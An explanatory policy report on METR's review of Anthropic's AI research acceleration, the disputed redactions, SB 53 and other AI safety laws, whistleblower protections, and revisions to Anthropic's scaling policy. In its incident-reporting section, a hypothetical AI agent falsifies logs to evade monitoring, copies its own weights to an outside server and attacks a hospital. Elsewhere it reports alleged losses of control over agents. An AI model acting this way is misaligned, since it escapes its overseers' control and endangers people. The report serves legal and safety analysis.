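METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, using the public report, a private version and other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the difference, so readers could not tell how large the understatement was.

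The other document was METR's own investigation of the pace of research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the material too sensitive.

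METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence, an index that combines many test scores, showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

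The index depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Results from internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-times acceleration, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

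#### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

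The second gap concerns whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign that a lack of data, computing power or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also said its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so outsiders, who have far less information, can't be confident either way.

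Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR wrote in its redaction summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

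METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal, and it did not claim to have made the evidence transparent. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

### Was Anthropic right to redact so much?

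Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's first RSO, who still leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments.

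This is a good reason to withhold specific techniques, because publishing a training method that explains much of the acceleration would help every rival, including those with weaker safeguards. It is a less convincing reason to withhold general reasoning about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, if METR could have explained that without describing the techniques. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text is of each kind.

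Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge because it had both commercial and safety reasons to redact this material. The company was two weeks away from its stock market listing, but investors would probably have welcomed evidence of rapid progress, so there is little reason to think the redactions hid bad news from them.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought a heavily redacted report was better than none. He also wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knew, a suggestion he credited to Kelsey Piper. That answers much of McCandlish's argument, because legislators could examine the evidence in private without giving competitors a roadmap. The danger of publishing the evidence does not explain why METR should be the only outside organisation to see it. A second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules could check METR's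 interpretation at little extra risk.

### What follows from reaching the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The RSP allows this because the threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has already seen.

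Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that, from her reading of the findings and the RSP, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line. METR's work may have prompted the company to change its position, but McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis of its progress and of where it stood against the RSP.

Several duties could follow from the announcement.

| Duty | When it applies | Position in early December 2026 |
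|---|---|---|
| Full external review of a Risk Report | The report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | Not yet due; the next Risk Report is due by February 2027 |
| Separate public analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than any already analysed in public | Due by 10 December if the announcement counts as such a decision |
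| Stronger security, monitoring and testing | The company reaches the threshold | Partly under way; Anthropic had launched its special security research projects by April |
| Delay development or deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Probably does not apply, because OpenAI is also making rapid progress |
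| Match competitors' safety measures, and delay until it does | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Probably does not apply, because such evidence would be hard to obtain |

It is too early to judge whether Anthropic has carried out the first duty, and the wording leaves the company some room to avoid it. The RSP applies the term "highly capable" to a model, but Anthropic's announcement was about its rate of progress and models it has yet to build. The RSO could so decide that no model in the next Risk Report is highly capable, which would make a review optional. That would be a strained reading, since the policy says the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of highly capable models.

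If the next report covers such a model, it would be hard to argue that a review was unnecessary. A Risk Report with redactions like those in METR's November study would almost certainly count as significantly redacted, because readers could not assess its main conclusions. The review would also have to cover the whole report, whereas METR's reviews of the August report covered two sections.

The 30-day analysis is more doubtful, because an announcement about future models might not count as a decision about one already in internal use. However, Models 3 and 4 are newer than anything in the August report, and METR's results suggest that the company's internal models are improving quickly. Outsiders may not know whether Anthropic has separately decided that one of them poses a much greater risk.

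The stronger safeguards include keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also plans to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched its "moonshot" projects to explore unusual ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers, though achieving that level of security is much harder than launching the research.

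Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which any developer at this threshold should be able to show that even a top-tier state could not easily steal or misuse its models, and that even its own chief executive could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. However, its next Risk Report must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard. An outside reviewer with the full text could then check the answer, including any part that Anthropic redacts.

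## What does the law now require, and whom does it protect?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also give some employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The EU has comparable rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. California's strongest whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, and it leaves out contractors.

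### Which companies and risks California covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

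The law is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
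- escape the control of its developer or user

A model that helped someone poison 40 people would not meet the law's threshold. Lost share value doesn't count as property damage, however large the loss.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the revenue test. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Their concern about the risk is reasonable, but the test spares small companies the cost of compliance. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might need rules later.

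### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, three of which concern how the company governs itself. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out the framework, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

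SB 53 does not require a responsible officer, a safety committee or a board vote. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the State Assembly shortly before the bill passed, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company could presumably comply by writing a framework in which its chief executive makes every decision alone. But it must follow whatever it writes, so a precise framework gives the state much more to enforce than a vague one. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

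A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. In that report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

These reports cover only models that the company makes available to others. For internal models, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's public records law. Anthropic could therefore have used its unreleased Model 2 all year without telling the public anything about it.

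Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply only to documents published to comply with SB 53, so they probably did not cover Anthropic's redactions from METR's November study.

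Developers must also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

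If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

#### How large the penalties are

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

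The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and a far smaller share for the leading developers. According to the Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. The business groups still thought $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

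### Whom California's whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for biological risks would presumably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard that the tests had failed would not.

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

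- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers

The right to report a danger is important because some dangerous decisions are legal. If a company's framework lets the chief executive release a risky model, doing so may break no rule. But the right covers only dangers that result from a catastrophic risk, so an employee who fears that a model will injure 30 people cannot rely on it.

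Other employees in California have narrower protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for the companies' staff, explains that the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken the law. SB 53 makes it illegal to break a published framework, so the salesperson could safely report that. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but the late amendments removed them. That is a serious gap, because AI companies use contractors for work such as testing models and rating their answers.

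| Person in California | Protected when reporting a violation of SB 53? | Protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that is legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Any other employee | Yes, under the general whistleblower law | Not under SB 53 |
| Contractor | Not under SB 53 | Not under SB 53 |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. "Illusion" goes too far, since covered employees gained real rights. The business groups, by contrast, thought existing law was sufficient and considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

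SB 53 does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist, though the employees asked for this protection in their 2024 open letter.

#### The anonymous channel

Every large developer must provide a reasonable process through which covered employees can report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the actions taken in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

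For covered employees, the monthly update partly makes up for the lack of deadlines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies on safety concerns.

An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation is stricter and protects only employees who have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel and still lose a retaliation case, which is a good reason to remain anonymous.

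#### Suing over retaliation

An employee who sues has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. Suppose a tester reports a missing safety assessment and gets their first bad performance review a month later. The tester doesn't have to prove that the report was the only reason, and the company will need strong evidence of poor work.

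A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from reporting. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. The company must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

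The EU's rules apply to models that companies deploy in the EU, starting at a lower level of computing power, 10^25 calculations. The AI Act sets the legal duties, and the EU's code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in other ways that it complies.

The code is much more specific than SB 53 about how a company organises itself. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks (broadly, the large-scale risks from the most capable models), and for checking internally that the process works. They must give the risk staff enough resources and independence, and let employees challenge decisions about risk. Outside evaluators should normally test each new frontier model, and the code recommends giving evaluation teams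 at least 20 business days with it.

The European AI Office receives a confidential report on each covered model, including the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Companies have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator may know much more than the public. OpenAI plans to review every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it won't consider an update necessary if it expects to release a more capable model within a month.

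Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, much more than California can impose.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, it protects contractors, former workers and job applicants. An employer with an internal channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time. Kodama and Chen note that the directive applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco can't normally use it. But companies that sign the code promise not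 to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks. The AI Office has an online tool for such reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. New York already has a general whistleblower law that covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects them when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be better protected than one who does the same work in California.

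Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to require outside safety auditors for AI companies, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028. California had dropped the same idea a year earlier.

### How one incident would be reported

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU code and also operates in New York. It runs an AI agent internally on a version of a model it sells in America and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, staff discover that the agent has falsified its logs to hide from the monitoring system, copied its own weights to an outside server and broken into the network of a German hospital. The hospital has lost access to its patient records. Two patients have been seriously injured because their treatment was delayed, and others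 are still in danger.

| Who must be told | Deadline | Latest date | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police or another suitable authority, under California law | 24 hours | 2 March | Patients are at imminent risk |
| European AI Office | 2 days | 3 March | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure |
| New York State | 72 hours | 4 March | A critical safety incident |
| European AI Office | 5 days | 6 March | The weights have left the company |
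| Cal OES | 15 days | 16 March | Loss of control caused injuries |
| European AI Office | 15 days | 16 March | Serious harm to health |

The company would probably combine some of these reports. It would have to send the AI Office further reports at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, then a final report giving the root cause within 60 days. California allows but does not require a company to amend its first report when it learns more.

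Suppose the hospital stopped the attack immediately and nobody was hurt. The EU would still require a report within five days because of the copied weights. In California, the main remaining ground for reporting would be that the model had deceived its developer. The company would have to decide whether the falsified logs showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it could easily persuade itself that they did not.

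An engineer on the monitoring team who disagreed could take the matter to the Attorney General. A contractor who had found the falsified logs would take a greater risk by doing so, even with the same evidence.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate compliance documents

SB 53 allows the Attorney General to seek a penalty against a company that breaks its own framework, but it lets the company choose which document is its framework. OpenAI has chosen its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. It would therefore be harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework.

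There are reasonable arguments for this. A company can experiment with ambitious safety practices in a voluntary policy without risking $1 million each time it misses a detail. If every promise carried a legal penalty, its lawyers would want fewer promises. One document can also describe the company's procedures in the different terms used by California and the EU.

Even so, the stricter promises have less legal force under this arrangement. In its legal document, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but does not attach fixed safeguards to each tier. It commits to "appropriate" safeguards and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it decides for itself what is appropriate and acceptable. The Preparedness Framework is more specific about when a model needs safeguards.

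Internal deployment is the most contentious subject. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, called Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework a weaker alternative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's legal document covers internal models only in some cases. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to internal use, but a very general description may be enough.

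Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin at length. According to thezvi's summary, he defended the compliance framework and the latest changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In a letter to legislators at the time, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

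The best technical safeguard may change within months, so there is good reason not to fix safeguards in a legal document. The need for flexibility is a weaker reason to avoid any firm commitment about internal use. Anthropic could, for example, bind itself to complete a risk assessment before giving staff wide access to a model, without specifying the methods.

The voluntary policies still have some legal effect. SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following its Preparedness Framework when its executives knew it was not, the Attorney General could bring a case without relying on the compliance document.

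### What has California enforced so far?

No company is known to have been penalised under SB 53. The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and that its framework called for safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in such cases. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. The dispute shows how much a company's liability can depend on the wording of its own framework.

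At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a senior Cal OES official, said the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily. The Assembly analysis suggests one reason it fell outside the rules, which is that late amendments had limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. That limit was probably a mistake, because an escape that injures nobody can still be a good warning of one that will.

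OpenAI seems to agree that the law is too weak. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The EU's rules did better in this case. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be.

California has used older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, accusing them of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims are under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on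 public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. In the statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

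The lawsuit could have greater consequences than a penalty under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be enormous.

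From January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to do the same for whistleblower reports. These anonymised summaries will give outsiders a little more information about how the law is working. They may show how many people used the channels, but not which companies they reported.

### What Congress has not yet passed

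No federal law is designed to protect AI company employees who report AI risks. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law. That would close two of the main gaps in California's rules. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

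Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, and a company that defied it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. California's penalty is much smaller, at $1 million per violation.

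Another proposal, the Frontier Act, became the basis for a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. thezvi thought Anthropic's version was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin also objected that the draft would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. A federal law would cover employees in every state, but workers in California could lose rights if it replaced SB 53 with something weaker.

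The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2025 the president signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. In late September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at a meeting with the president. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that they agreed to maintain "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, so an employee who sees those controls fail still depends mainly on state law for protection.

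## Do the rules bind companies that can rewrite them?

A company's own safety framework binds it only until its leaders change it. Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026 but has not yet published it. Some of these changes gave the companies new duties, but the promises most likely to stop a model have weakened.

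### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees can object, but the board does not need their consent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Outsiders may therefore first learn of a change that day.

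OpenAI gives its directors a smaller role in changing its Preparedness Framework than Anthropic's directors have in changing their company's rules. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and then the company's leadership decides, much as it does with a model release. Executives can therefore change the rules meant to restrain them, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee. Anthropic's executives at least need the directors' votes, although there is no known case of the directors refusing.

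### Promises that Anthropic dropped before 2026

Anthropic made the first big revision to its safety rules in October 2024, after the company found in a review that it had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but this was also the first time the company relaxed a requirement after missing it.

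A more important promise concerned ASL-4, one of the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) into which Anthropic arranged its safeguards in 2023. Anthropic described the first few levels in detail and left ASL-4 for later, but promised to define its tests before training a model that needed ASL-3 protections. Otherwise, the company might write the rules for a very dangerous model after building it, when it would have strong reasons to make them easy.

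Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It argued that its capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, since a model can be far more advanced in one field than in another. It promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. By then it had described some higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but, as Williams and Freund note, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The objection to levels was reasonable, but Anthropic could have kept the purpose of the promise by agreeing to write the tests for each threshold before a model came close to it.

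Eight days before that launch, version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to change the risk much. But one thief would be enough, because anyone who copied the weights could publish them. The timing also counted against the change, since Anthropic was redefining a standard that it would soon have to meet.

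### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment to hold back a model that lacked those safeguards.

Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions of the commitment. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made Anthropic's existing safeguards the starting point, whereas earlier versions had started from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were careless. Anthropic now promises much stricter safeguards only if its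 rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time models approached the thresholds, but governments moved slowly and the political mood turned against regulation.

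The thresholds also proved less clear than Anthropic had expected. In biology, its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before it ended. A company that pauses on evidence like this will struggle to persuade others to join it.

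Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security level, SL5, that would protect a model's weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

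Mowshowitz accepts that a company should say in advance if it won't keep a promise, and he thanks Anthropic for doing so. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Governments had particular reason to feel let down, because Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2024 promise in Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risk stayed above the company's own thresholds.

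The critics' best argument is that a promise to pause matters when pausing would make a company lose ground to competitors. A company with no serious rivals could pause without having promised to. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing its promise, and a rule that a company drops when it faces competition gives outsiders very little assurance.

Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but came to a more favourable view. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports. They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals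 did, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals.

### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gave the fullest defence of the change. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal interest in the company's success.

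Karnofsky maintains that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. The policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that.

Karnofsky's practical argument is that a target motivates people only if they can reach it. ASL-3 worked because it was difficult but possible. Engineers, sales staff and outside partners had to cooperate to make Claude resistant to jailbreaks about biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. The higher levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do that without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models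 so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff who knew that a finding of high risk would have such consequences were under pressure not to reach one.

The non-binding goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are meant to be ambitious but achievable. There is some early evidence that this approach works. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 to match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it could have made success more likely by setting an easier goal.

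The replies to Karnofsky were mostly about trust. One reader reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing the state of the art. The reader argued that if the company could revise the policy whenever it liked, a pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Others said that people had made career decisions based on the commitment. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

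He also rejected the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, pointing out that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. That is evidence of resistance inside the company, but it doesn't help outsiders much, because they could not take part and Anthropic made four more amendments in the next five months.

Another reply challenged the idea of a careful company that has to keep up with careless ones. It argued that a developer is careful because of how it behaves, so one that matches its least careful rival's speed may no longer count as careful. Karnofsky would presumably answer that two companies can move equally fast with very different safeguards. He also believes that a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. He may be right about the politics, but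 Anthropic can influence them. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for stronger rules than it has so far.

### Rewording the threshold for AI research

Anthropic has changed its definition of dangerous AI research ability several times as its models have approached it. In October 2024 the threshold was a model that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split this into a lower level, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a higher level, AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. The requirement for a written case on misalignment applied at the lower level.

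Version 3.0 removed the lower level and kept a single threshold based on the higher one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was getting hard to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level. The timing looks suspicious, though the rewrite had been under way for a year and Anthropic had already voluntarily published a sabotage report on the model.

The next two changes were narrower. In April, version 3.1 set the test as doubled AI progress rather than doubled researcher productivity. Doubled progress is harder to reach, because twice as much research effort usually produces less than twice as much progress.

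In July, version 3.4 clarified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a company's models normally improve by 10 points a year on some index. A shortage of chips would cut this to 5 points, but AI tools bring it back to 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools but no faster than before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and here progress might stay steady. That is a sensible account of its purpose, but both clarifications made the threshold harder to cross.

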